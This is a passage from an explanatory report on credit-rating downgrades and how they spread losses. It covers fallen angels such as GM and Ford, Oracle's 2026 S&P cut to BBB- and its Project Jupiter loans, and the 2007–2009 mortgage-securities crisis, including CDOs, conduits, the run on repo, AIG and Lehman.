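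Some hedge funds lost heavily as well. Many had bet that GM's bonds would do better than its shares. The day before the downgrade, the investor Kirk Kerkorian offered to buy GM shares at well above the market price. The shares jumped, the bonds fell after the downgrade, and these funds lost on both sides of the bet. Others lost money on tranches of credit default swaps when prices moved in ways they had not modelled.

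The disturbance lasted weeks, and no wider crisis followed. GM went bankrupt in 2009, while Ford avoided bankruptcy and regained investment-grade ratings in 2012. The market can therefore absorb a very large fallen angel when the economy is growing, the trouble is confined to one industry and investors can see it coming. Investors might see an AI company's downgrade coming too, but it might happen when the economy is not growing and the trouble is not confined to one industry. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Oracle's bonds in Bloomberg's index at about $117 billion, so Oracle would also be a very large fallen angel.

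Ford's second fall to junk, in March 2020, is a less useful test because the Federal Reserve announced two weeks later that it would buy bonds from some companies that had just lost their investment-grade ratings. Nobody can know how well private buyers would have coped with that year's fallen angels without that support.

### Does a downgrade cause trouble or record it?

Sceptics argue that downgrades come too late to matter much. In a 2004 paper, John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White compared credit default swap prices with Moody's announcements. They found that swap prices tended to rise before downgrades, and that the downgrades themselves added no significant information. Agencies move slowly partly because they try to avoid rating changes that they would later have to reverse.

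In 2026, market prices again imply more credit risk than the ratings do. *Credit Markets Brand Oracle* (Scott, 2026) reports that insuring SpaceX's debt for five years cost 2.96 percent a year on 25 November, a price that IFR considers typical of a junk-rated company. If creditors recovered 40 cents on the dollar in a default, that price would imply a 22 percent chance of default within five years, compared with about 1.5 percent for BBB companies in the past, though part of the price pays swap sellers for bearing risk. For CoreWeave, the price had reached 13.14 percent, which Scott translates into a 68 percent chance of default. Investors have already priced in most of what they would learn from a downgrade of either company now.

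A rating can affect prices even when it contains no new information. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested this in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010). In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed regulated investors to use ratings from a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. Those ratings were already public, so the decision gave investors no new information about the companies. Yet yields moved in the direction of the DBRS ratings. A DBRS rating one notch better than the other agencies' reduced a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, and the effect was larger near the line between investment grade and junk.

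Lehman's index change in 2005 provides similar evidence without any change in regulation. Zhihua Chen and colleagues found that bonds the new rule would reclassify from junk to investment grade rose in price. The rule didn't change the companies' likelihood of default, but it would let more funds own their bonds.

These results show that the sceptics overstate their case, though they are right about part of the cost. Much of the rise in refinancing costs comes from investors' own doubts, which would exist without the agencies. SpaceX would already have to pay more for a new bond than it did in June. But a downgrade also triggers step-ups, collateral calls, capital charges and index rules, which a fall in the bond's price does not.

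Selling is harder to classify, because investors who expect a downgrade may sell in advance. Some of them may do so only because they expect index funds to sell later. The price then falls before the announcement and hardly moves on the day. Studies that measure price changes just around the announcement miss the earlier fall, so they probably understate how much the investment-grade line matters.

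### Ratings that the public cannot see

The argument that prices move first only applies where there is a market price, and insurers also own many private loans and notes that hardly ever trade. Ratings on these securities are often private too. The agency gives them only to the borrower and the investors, usually in a letter.

A borrower may choose a private rating to keep its finances confidential, or because the deal is too small to justify a public one. Insurers rely on private rating letters because the NAIC generally converts an approved agency's rating into a capital charge automatically. Without a rating, the insurer would have to submit the investment to the NAIC's own analysts, which takes longer and may produce a less favourable result.

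The number of privately rated securities at American insurers rose from fewer than 3,000 in 2019 to more than 8,000 in 2023, according to the NAIC. Its analysts compared 109 private ratings with their own assessments and found that the private ones were, on average, 2.7 notches higher. The gap was wider at smaller agencies. The sample was small and limited to securities the analysts had assessed themselves, so the 2.7-notch average may not hold for private ratings in general. But honest disagreement should produce differences in both directions, so it does not easily explain an average gap this large. BIS economists warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies may have commercial reasons to give favourable ratings.

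A three-notch rating error matters most near the investment-grade line. Suppose a life insurer owns $1 billion of private data-centre notes that are rated BBB but should be rated BB. Its basic capital charge is about $15 million instead of about $45 million. If the agency corrects the rating after a tenant gets into trouble, the insurer needs another $30 million of capital just as the notes become hard to sell. Several insurers may own notes that depend on the same tenant, and they would all need extra capital at once.

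Some private placements for AI data centres avoid this problem. S&P published its rating of Hyperion's notes and its reasoning, and investors could check the rating against the price of Meta's own bonds. Neither safeguard exists for a loan with an unpublished rating to a developer whose tenant is unrated. Since January 2026 the NAIC's analysts have been able to challenge a rating they consider at least three notches too high. This should catch the worst cases, but an insurer could still count a junk loan as investment grade if its rating were two notches too high.

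## Oracle's downgrade in 2026 and its effects

In September 2025 Oracle signed a contract to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing power over five years, starting in 2027. Oracle's shares reached a record that month. By early December 2026 they had lost 70 percent of their value (Coleman 2026, *ORCL*), and S&P rated the company one notch above junk.

Oracle has to pay for data centres and chips before OpenAI pays to use them. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion and its binding leases and equipment orders at another $300 billion. Scott's figure for the debt at the end of August is higher, at $156 billion, probably because it includes leases that have begun. Oracle's revenue in the fiscal year to May 2026 was only $67 billion.

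Oracle responds to worries about its debt by pointing to its backlog of signed contracts, which reached $664 billion in August. It expects to turn only 13 percent of that, or about $86 billion, into revenue within a year. Dubitsky also points out that Oracle's leases last much longer than its customers' contracts, so Oracle would still owe rent if OpenAI left after five years.

### S&P's decision in July

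S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July 2026, with a stable outlook. It said the AI business needed heavy upfront investment and long data-centre leases, according to Sina's *标普下调甲骨文信用评级至“BBB-”，称AI基础设施投资加大信用风险* (2026). Oracle's free cash flow was minus $24 billion in fiscal 2026, and S&P thought the deficit could reach $42 billion in fiscal 2027, which ends in May 2027. Stanciuc reports that roughly half of Oracle's contracted revenue depended on one customer.

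After talking to Oracle, S&P also raised its forecast of the company's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion, according to Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

Moody's and Fitch kept their July ratings of Baa2 and BBB on 2 November, leaving both one notch above S&P's new rating. Moody's outlook remained negative. It thought the AI programme, including chips and leased sites, might cost more than $500 billion, and it worried about how Oracle would fund this and how much it depended on OpenAI (东方财富网). Fitch kept a stable outlook because it expected free cash flow to be clearly positive in fiscal 2029, when it forecast revenue of more than $180 billion.

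### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre campus in southern New Mexico and a central part of the OpenAI contract. *Oracle releases new energy-specific proposals for "Project Jupiter" in Santa Teresa* (Zepeda, 2026) puts its expected cost at nearly $165 billion. About 20 banks lent the developers $18 billion in late 2025 to start construction, relying on Oracle's promise to lease the site. Banks that arrange such a large loan usually plan to keep part of it and sell the rest to other lenders.

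The project was already in difficulty before the downgrade. In early July it still lacked approval from the state's environment department, and Oracle had just revised its energy plans. Later that summer the state land commissioner rejected part of the project, delaying it further, according to *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026).

On 18 September, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. At those prices, the $18 billion of loans was worth $16.0 billion to $16.4 billion. 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* cites a *Financial Times* report that efforts to sell the loans more widely had stalled, leaving the banks with more Oracle-linked debt than they had planned to hold.

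A bank that sells a loan at 90 cents on the dollar has to record the loss. If it keeps the loan and still expects full repayment, it can usually keep valuing it near face value, so many banks will prefer to wait. But each bank is willing to lend only so much against Oracle's promises, so the unsold loans leave less for Oracle's next data centre. Some banks may instead buy credit default swaps on Oracle, which would raise the price of the swaps, and other investors may read that rise as a sign that default has become more likely.

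### The force majeure notice

On 24 September it emerged that Oracle had sent Jupiter's developer a force majeure notice. Force majeure clauses excuse or delay a party's obligations when events outside its control interfere. The notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments but did not cancel the lease. The developers owe the $18 billion in debt and Oracle owes them rent, though the title of Salas (2026), *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt*, could suggest that the debt was Oracle's.

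Peck reports that swap prices on Oracle rose that day and that its bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar, according to PitchBook. Spreads also jumped on notes for other data centres that Oracle plans to rent, but had partly fallen back by the evening. Investors in those notes also depend on Oracle's willingness to pay rent on time, though they had no direct stake in New Mexico's permits.

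A bond can fall to 77 cents on the dollar without investors expecting to lose 23 percent of their money. Suppose a bond with 29 years left pays 6 percent a year and originally sold at face value. At 77 cents it yields about 8.1 percent, 2.1 percentage points more than when it was sold. If Treasury yields had risen by half a point since then, that alone would have reduced the price to about 94 cents. Most of the remaining fall would reflect a wider spread on Oracle's debt.

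Johnathan Owen of TwentyFour Asset Management thought the notice was partly good news for bondholders, because a company should not want to pay rent on a building that does not exist. If Oracle delayed its rent, it would have more cash to pay them, and Jupiter's lenders would bear more of the cost. Oracle's swap price still rose, probably because investors worried more about late revenue from OpenAI or took the notice as a sign that Oracle needed to save cash.

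Oracle said Project Jupiter was still on schedule. Its executives visited New Mexico in October to describe the construction, but another permit proceeding had been delayed, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

### Loan sales and record prices

Oracle could still raise money. On 3 November it priced $20 billion of new securities, split between shares and bonds. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that a seller, later identified as the Dutch bank ING, was auctioning about $500 million of data-centre loans. Ehsan (2026) notes in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that banks usually sell such loans quietly, one at a time. ING offered a dozen together, with bids due on 19 November.

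Only $25 million of the package was tied to the New Mexico site. ING had not confirmed the sale, and it might have been selling to reduce its exposure to the industry or free up capital, so the auction is weak evidence that the loans had gone bad. Oracle's shares fell 6.9 percent on the day of the report, but the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, so most of that drop was probably part of a wider sell-off.

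OpenAI's finances were also a growing concern. According to 高, an internal presentation in July forecast that OpenAI would burn through $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. In November it raised $11 billion after reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, Dubitsky writes. On 4 December, reports said that OpenAI was nearly 20 percent short of its fourth-quarter revenue goal. Oracle's shares closed down 9.4 percent, according to Coleman. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story, reports that the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47 percent.

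The price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years also reached a record that day, at 3.85 percent a year. Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) gives the same price, citing the data provider Markit. Coleman reports that this price implies a 29 percent chance of default within five years, though the true odds are probably lower, as with CoreWeave.

### How much did the downgrade cause?

Swap prices help to separate the effects of the downgrade from those of Oracle's other troubles. The table combines figures from Dubitsky, Scott and Eastmoney. The August price is calculated from the 73 percent rise Scott reports for the three months to 25 November.

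| Date | Annual price of a five-year swap | Rating changes since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under 0.6% | |
| Late August 2026 | About 2.2% | S&P cut Oracle by one notch |
| 12 November | About 3.0% | None |
| 25 November | 3.77% | None |
| 4 December | 3.85% | None |

Oracle's swap price rose by about as much between late August and early December as it had in the previous nine months, even though no agency changed the company's rating in the later period. Swap prices for SpaceX and CoreWeave also reached records in late November. S&P had not downgraded SpaceX, so worries about AI in general probably explain much of the rise in Oracle's price. OpenAI's revenue is the most likely explanation for the jump on 4 December.

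The stock market's reaction in July also showed little sign of a large shock. Oracle's shares rose 2.7 percent on the day of the downgrade, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026), although S&P may have announced it after the market closed. Stanciuc reports a fall of nearly 6 percent, apparently a week later. By then the yield on Oracle's ten-year bonds was already closer to that of junk bonds than to that of investment-grade bonds.

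The Jupiter loans are harder to explain because Oracle's credit and the project's permits worsened together. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the downgrade's share. Between November 2025 and late August, the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose by about 1.6 percentage points. If the loans had three years left and lenders wanted the same increase in their interest, the loans' value would fall by:

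1.6/1.06 + 1.6/1.06² + 1.6/1.06³ ≈ 4.3 cents on the dollar

The actual discount was 9 to 11 cents. Even if the downgrade had caused the entire rise in the swap price, which is very unlikely, more than half of the discount would remain unexplained. The most likely reasons for the rest are permits, construction risk and a shortage of buyers for such a large loan. The estimate is approximate because swaps cover Oracle's unsecured debt, while the Jupiter loans have a building site as collateral.

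The downgrade probably had more influence on Oracle's own decisions. S&P gave Oracle a stable outlook partly because the company was willing to sell shares, and in November Oracle sold $10 billion of them at a price far below the previous year's peak. It needed the money anyway, but with a higher rating it could have borrowed more of it. The downgrade also made later bad news more dangerous, because one more cut by S&P would reduce Oracle's rating to junk.

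### The dispute over the rating

Kevin Koharki, who teaches accounting at Purdue University, argues that S&P's own figures do not support an investment-grade rating for Oracle. S&P conceded on a call on 13 July that Oracle's credit measures were not investment grade at present. It kept the rating at investment grade because it expected Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow" in the third, fourth and fifth years of its AI contracts.

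A rating is supposed to look ahead, so S&P can reasonably give weight to future cash. But S&P also called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility and said AI infrastructure has no moat, meaning no lasting protection from competitors. Koharki's best argument is to ask how S&P, given those views, can be confident of large cash flows several years away.

Koharki's argument about interest is weaker. S&P forecasts that Oracle's debt will rise 412 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs only 271 percent, which would reduce its average interest rate by more than a quarter. He thinks this makes no sense for a company whose credit is getting worse. But companies add interest on unfinished buildings to the cost of the buildings instead of reporting it as an expense, though Oracle still has to pay that interest in cash. Debt taken on late in a year also adds only a few months'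 interest to that year. These effects could explain some of the gap between the growth in debt and in interest costs.

Rod Dubitsky calculates that Oracle's leverage is 9.3 times its earnings and thinks its rating should be about six notches lower, around single-B or CCC. Moody's puts Oracle's adjusted debt at a little over four times EBITDA. If Moody's counts about $156 billion of debt, Oracle's EBITDA is somewhat under $39 billion, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean obligations of up to $360 billion. Dubitsky must therefore be counting more than half of the $300 billion of leases and equipment orders as debt. Like the adjusted ratio for Meta, Dubitsky's ratio is a stress test rather than a forecast.

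Dubitsky also estimates that the build-out would fall $172 billion short if customers paid only 75 percent of what they have agreed to, and $514 billion short if they paid 25 percent. Extrapolating linearly to full payment gives a shortfall of about $1 billion, so on his figures Oracle would barely break even. His worst case is probably too harsh, because Oracle could cancel some spending or rent the capacity to others. But it could not escape leases it has already signed, and only one of its five main AI campuses is running.

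His criticism of Oracle's recent cash flow is convincing. Oracle reported free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion for the quarter to August, after $28.5 billion of capital spending, so its operating cash flow was about $23 billion. Customers paying in advance provided nearly half of that. Without those payments, free cash flow would have been about minus $16 billion. Like CoreWeave with its prepayments, Oracle will not receive that cash again when it delivers the computing power.

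Oracle says its business is in good shape and that it has arranged all the money it needs for the OpenAI contract, including finance from suppliers. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Its cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled in the year to August, which gives the forecast some support.

The money should last through this fiscal year. Oracle had $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August and then raised $20 billion. If S&P is right about a $42 billion deficit for the full year, Oracle still had to cover about $36.6 billion after the first quarter, as well as roughly $4.3 billion of dividends:

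$36.4 billion + $20 billion − $36.6 billion − $4.3 billion ≈ $15.5 billion left in May 2027

That would have to last Oracle through the first half of fiscal 2028, when it still expects to spend more cash than it takes in. Oracle could manage with help from suppliers and more advance payments, but a long delay at a site like Jupiter could leave it short of cash.

According to Koharki, S&P could lower Oracle's rating if the company fails to produce positive free cash flow in 2028. If that means the full fiscal year, Oracle could meet its own forecast of positive free cash flow in the second half and still miss S&P's target, because the second half might not make up for the first.

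S&P also credits Oracle for its commitment to staying investment grade, which Dubitsky ridicules as a mere promise. The promise has some value because Oracle can act on it by selling shares, slowing its investment or cutting its dividend, which cost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026. But the share price is 70 percent below its peak, so Oracle would have to sell more than three times as many shares as it would have then to raise the same amount.

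Oracle's finances in late 2026 look more like those of a junk-rated company, as S&P almost admits. The case for BBB- depends on revenue from OpenAI that has barely begun. But market prices do not support a rating as low as CCC. In late November, insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which S&P had rated B+ in the spring, cost more than three times as much as insuring Oracle's. Oracle's results on 14 December will show more about its spending, but little about whether OpenAI can pay from 2027.

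### What a cut to junk would set off

If S&P alone cut Oracle to BB+, Oracle's bonds would stay in Bloomberg's investment-grade index, because the middle of its three ratings would still be BBB. The bonds would leave the index only if Moody's or Fitch also cut Oracle by two notches. Most life insurers' capital charges would not change either, since regulators use the middle rating when there are three. S&P's cut could still immediately trigger contract terms tied specifically to its rating.

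If a second agency followed, index funds would have to sell. Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the index in July, and they would make up about 7 percent of an enlarged junk-bond market. Suppose every investor in that market was willing to put up to 3 percent of its money into Oracle:

3% × ($1,500 billion + $117 billion) ≈ $49 billion

Insurers, flexible investment-grade funds and other investors would have to hold the remaining $68 billion. Many of them already own Oracle bonds and could keep them, so $68 billion is not a forecast of forced sales. Prices have already fallen a long way, which should attract some buyers before a downgrade.

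Oracle would not have to replace all this debt quickly. Fitch says about $10 billion falls due in fiscal 2028 and the last bonds mature in 2066. If Oracle refinanced that $10 billion at a rate 3.5 percentage points higher, it would pay another $350 million a year in interest, compared with total interest of $1.4 billion in the latest quarter alone. But Oracle would probably lose access to commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell to money-market funds and other cautious investors. Suppliers might also want deposits or faster payment while Oracle is relying on them for finance.

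New data centres could be the larger problem. The $14 billion of notes for Oracle's Michigan campus would probably become junk too, but the money for that site has already been raised. Developers of sites that still need loans would have to pay more interest, put in more equity or find another guarantor, and some sites that Oracle needs for OpenAI might not get built.

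## How mortgage securities spread losses in 2007–2009

Between 2007 and 2009, losses on risky American home loans grew into the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. Banks failed in the United States and Europe, and companies that had nothing to do with housing struggled to borrow. The American unemployment rate rose from 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. About four million families had lost their homes by January 2011, when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress created to investigate the crisis, published its report.

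The losses began with subprime mortgages, which lenders made to home buyers whose credit was too weak for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy ordinary American mortgages and package them into securities. Lenders made $97 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, or 22 percent of that year's new mortgages (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009, *The Economics of Structured Finance*).

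### The size of the original losses

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, said in *Economic Challenges* (2010) that subprime mortgages were probably less than 1 percent of the world's financial assets. In a later speech reported by UPI (2012), he put the total outstanding in 2007 at well under $1 trillion.

If borrowers had defaulted on half of $1 trillion in loans and lenders had recovered half of the defaulted amount, the loss would have been $250 billion. *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (Brunnermeier, 2009) reports that American shares lost about $8 trillion between October 2007 and October 2008, or 32 times as much.

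Investors had also lost heavily when the dot-com bubble burst a few years earlier, but only a mild recession followed. Bernanke, quoted in Wrightson's *Overview*, admitted that this experience had led officials to underestimate the damage from falling house prices. In September 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to distinguish the triggers of the crisis from the vulnerabilities that amplified it. The main trigger was losses on subprime mortgages, and the vulnerabilities lay in how investors had packaged the loans and borrowed against them.

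### From weak mortgages to top ratings

A bank that plans to keep a mortgage for 30 years has good reason to check whether the borrower can pay. By the early 2000s, many lenders instead sold their mortgages within months to firms that pooled thousands of them into securities. Some lenders stopped asking for proof of income. They assumed house prices would keep rising, so a borrower in difficulty could refinance or sell.

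The firms divided each pool into tranches. Investors around the world wanted the AAA tranches, but the BBB tranches were harder to sell. Banks therefore gathered BBB tranches from many pools into a new security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. According to the Commission, securities firms argued that the BBB tranches were unlikely to fail together, and the rating agencies agreed. Most of the CDO's debt could then be rated AAA, even though it was backed entirely by BBB tranches.

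Coval and colleagues explain the arithmetic with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of default. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent:

chance that the senior claim fails = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

chance that the junior claim fails = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

A bank can combine this junior claim with one from an identical pool and divide the pair again. The new senior claim fails only if both junior claims fail:

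0.19 × 0.19 ≈ 3.6%

The new senior claim, made from two very risky claims, looks safer than the original bonds. But if all four bonds always default together, it has a 10 percent chance of failing, nearly three times the estimate.

Mortgages are likely to default together when house prices fall nationwide, because borrowers who cannot pay can no longer refinance or sell at a profit. The United States had not had such a fall since the Second World War, so past data made the risk look small. In March 2007, after prices had begun to fall, Fitch told the fund manager First Pacific Advisors that its model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period.

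### How small errors became large ones

To measure how much such mistakes matter, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default within five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. In every pool, the junior tranche absorbed the first 6 percent of losses, the middle tranche the next 6 percent and the senior tranche the rest. The economists then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO and divided it the same way.

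They rated each tranche by its simulated chance of loss, then raised the bonds' chance of default to see which tranches would keep their ratings.

| Chance that each bond defaults | Middle tranche of the second CDO | Senior tranche of the second CDO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the original estimate) | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | BBB range | AAA |
| 10% | Too risky for any rating | AAA |
| 12.5% | Too risky for any rating | Single-B range |

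At a 10 percent chance of default, the middle tranche of the second CDO lost half of its expected payments, while the senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01 percent. The second round of pooling therefore produced securities that could not withstand a large error, unlike the senior securities from the first round. The simulation does not represent any actual market, but it made CDOs look safer by assuming that defaults in different pools were unrelated, when real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices.

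The share of CDOs that contained other securitised debt rose from 2.6 percent in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by such debt, and 14 percent of those initially rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch arranged that year, 27 were eventually downgraded to junk.

The ratings also did not reflect when a security was likely to default, and better estimates of how often it would default would not have fixed this. A varied pool protects a senior tranche against defaults by individual borrowers, so the tranche fails mainly when the whole economy is in trouble, whereas a company's bond can fail at any time. The two may have the same chance of default and so the same rating, but the tranche's losses tend to come when its owner's other investments are also losing money. Coval and colleagues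 argue that investors accepted far too little interest for taking this risk.

### Vehicles that returned the losses to banks

Banks kept much of the risk that securitisation was supposed to spread among investors outside the banking system, partly through vehicles called conduits. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits from 2001 to 2009. A typical conduit bought assets that matured in three to five years and funded them by issuing asset-backed commercial paper, most of which fell due within 30 days. If the conduit could not refinance the paper, the bank that had set it up usually had to repay the lenders.

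Banks did this largely to reduce the capital they needed. Capital is the owners' money, which takes the first losses. A bank with $10 billion of ordinary loans on its balance sheet needed about $800 million of capital under international rules. If it moved the loans to a conduit and gave the most common kind of guarantee, it needed at most a tenth of that, or $80 million, while bearing almost the same risk.

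By July 2007 conduits owed $1.3 trillion. Their main lenders were money market funds, which savers and companies use much like bank accounts. That month IKB, a small German bank, could not honour its guarantee to a conduit and needed a €3.5 billion rescue. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Fed's benchmark rate. Many money market funds refused to lend again, and the amount of asset-backed commercial paper outstanding fell to $833 billion by December.

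The outside investors who lent to the conduits lost very little. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and that every investor with the most common guarantee was repaid in full. They estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion on the conduits' assets, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. Because that estimate rests on assumed loss rates, the repayment record is much stronger evidence that banks, not outside investors, bore most of the losses.

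Regulators in Spain and Portugal did not allow banks to save capital in this way, and banks there did not set up conduits. This is evidence that the capital rules were an important reason for the guarantees.

### Thin capital and forced sales

Banks had little capital to absorb these losses. The ten largest American banking organisations had $34 of tangible assets for every dollar of tangible common equity, according to testimony by Thomas Hoenig, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. A fall of about 3 percent in the value of those assets would have wiped out the equity. If the banks had held $15 of assets per dollar of equity, wiping it out would have taken a fall of more than 6 percent.

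A firm with so much debt may have to sell assets long before it runs out of equity. Brunnermeier gives the example of an investor who buys $100 million of securities with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of debt. If the securities fall 5 percent, to $95 million, the investor has only $5 million of its own money left. To return to its original ten-to-one ratio of securities to its own money, it must sell $45 million of securities, nearly half its holdings, leaving $50 million.

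The investor's sales push prices down further, so other investors with similar debts lose money and have to sell too. Lenders often become more cautious at the same time. If they required the investor to supply 20 percent of the price instead of 10, its $5 million would support only $25 million of securities, and it would have to sell $70 million. Brunnermeier calls these two processes the loss spiral and the margin spiral.

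Investors with cash could have stopped the spirals by buying, but many preferred to wait for lower prices. Banks also kept more cash because they did not know how much their own conduits would need or which other banks had large hidden losses. A sound bank could therefore have trouble borrowing from another sound bank.

The effect of forced sales on prices is hard to measure because mortgage securities would have lost value anyway as defaults rose. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, interviewed officials and market participants for a 2009 report. Some said that sales had caused downward spirals, while others said they had generally not seen this.

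### The run on repo

Investment banks could not take ordinary deposits, so they relied heavily on repo, short for repurchase agreements. In a repo, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan with the security as collateral. The haircut is the amount by which the security's value exceeds the loan. Bankruptcy law lets repo lenders sell the collateral immediately if the borrower fails. In *Regulating the Shadow Banking System*, Gorton and Metrick (2010) consider this crucial to the market's growth.

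A repo lender can withdraw its money as quickly as a bank depositor but doesn't have a depositor's government insurance. It can refuse to renew the loan, or lend less against the same security. Investment banks and other securities dealers were borrowing about $2.5 trillion in repo in July 2007. If the average haircut had risen by 10 percentage points, they would have needed to find another $250 billion, as much as the loss in the subprime example above.

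*Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) tracks the prices of hundreds of securitised bonds through the crisis, including many backed by non-housing assets such as credit-card debt. Yields on these bonds, and interest rates on repo loans against them, rose along with a measure of how worried banks were about lending to one another. This suggests that the trouble spread through doubts about the borrowers as well as losses on the collateral. The average haircut in the paper's index rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008.

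Other economists doubt that the run on repo was so large. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov examined lending by money market funds and securities lenders. They found that repo had financed only a small part of the riskier securities before the crisis, and that it shrank much less than asset-backed commercial paper did. But the decline in repo hurt a few investment banks badly.

Gorton, Metrick and Ross reply in *Who Ran on Repo?* (2020) that data from regulated lenders miss the most important part of the run, because many lenders were lightly regulated or not regulated at all. In *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response* (2018), Gorton, Laarits and Metrick looked at the collateral that firms brought to the Fed's emergency lending programmes. They found that the size of a security's haircut helped to predict whether firms would bring it. This is good evidence that private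 lenders were withdrawing, but it does not show how much they withdrew in total. The run on commercial paper is much better documented, while repo probably mattered most to individual investment banks.

### AIG and the failure of insurance

Some banks thought they had insured themselves against losses on CDOs. American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, had sold them credit default swaps on the most senior tranches. It earned a small fee for each swap and expected never to have to pay out. AIG began to withdraw from this business in 2006, according to the Commission, but securities firms kept creating CDOs and held more of the risk themselves.

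Many of the swaps required AIG to hand over cash as the insured securities fell in value, even without a default, and more if rating agencies cut AIG's own rating. All three large agencies cut it on 15 September 2008. AIG had many profitable insurance businesses, but it could not sell them fast enough to raise the cash. The next day the Fed agreed to lend it $85 billion in return for a stake of about 80 percent.

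AIG's customers faced wrong-way risk, because the fall in house prices that made the protection they had bought valuable also threatened AIG. Without the Fed's loan, banks that had counted their CDOs as insured would have had to record losses on those CDOs all at once.

### From a downgraded security to Lehman Brothers

Suppose that in early 2007 an investment bank owned a AAA tranche of a CDO worth $100 million and borrowed $98 million against it in repo every night. The tranche could help to bring down the bank in four steps:

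1. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage securities, and in October Moody's downgraded CDOs that contained them, including this one.
2. The tranche's price fell to $80 million, and repo lenders raised their haircut from 2 to 20 percent. They would now lend only $64 million, so the bank had to find $34 million in cash.
3. Selling the tranche would have set a low price for similar ones that the bank owned, so it sold better assets instead. That lowered the prices of securities unrelated to housing.
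4. Lenders noticed the bank's losses and wondered what else it was hiding. Eventually they refused to lend to it even against good collateral.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by staff working for Senators Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, called the mass downgrades of mortgage securities the "immediate trigger" of the crisis, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The report says that on one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or issued warnings on more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Investors had known since February 2007 that subprime defaults were rising, but the downgrades still forced some of them to sell. Others had relied on the ratings and now had no idea what their securities were worth.

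Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big American investment banks, reached the fourth step in March 2008. Hedge funds withdrew their money, and the bank suddenly could no longer borrow in repo. The Fed helped JPMorgan Chase buy it for $2 a share, later raised to $10. The shares had traded at around $150 less than a year before.

Investors then looked for the next bank with the same weaknesses, and many thought it was Lehman Brothers. At the end of 2007, Lehman's property investments and related securities were worth more than four times its equity, according to the Commission, so a fall of less than 25 percent in their value would have wiped out the equity. Much of this investment was in commercial property, so subprime losses were only part of Lehman's problem. Its lenders also worried that it depended on short-term borrowing.

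Lehman's shares plunged on 9 September 2008, when it became clear that the state-controlled Korea Development Bank would not buy the bank. Money market funds, including Dreyfus, stopped lending to Lehman in the repo market, according to Crane Data's account of the Commission's findings. Over the following weekend, Barclays and Bank of America refused to buy the bank without a government guarantee, which officials would not give. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September.

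The losses then spread to people who had never owned a mortgage security. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held Lehman's commercial paper, could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors hurried to withdraw from similar funds, which then had much less to lend to the many other companies that had been selling them commercial paper to cover everyday costs such as wages. Banks bought credit default swaps on one another, and swap prices for the big investment banks almost doubled in a week.

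The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and the Fed lent to the remaining investment banks and bought commercial paper. The Fed's balance sheet grew from $1.2 trillion in November 2007 to $2.3 trillion in December 2008. The economy kept shrinking until mid-2009.

### What the Commission disagreed about

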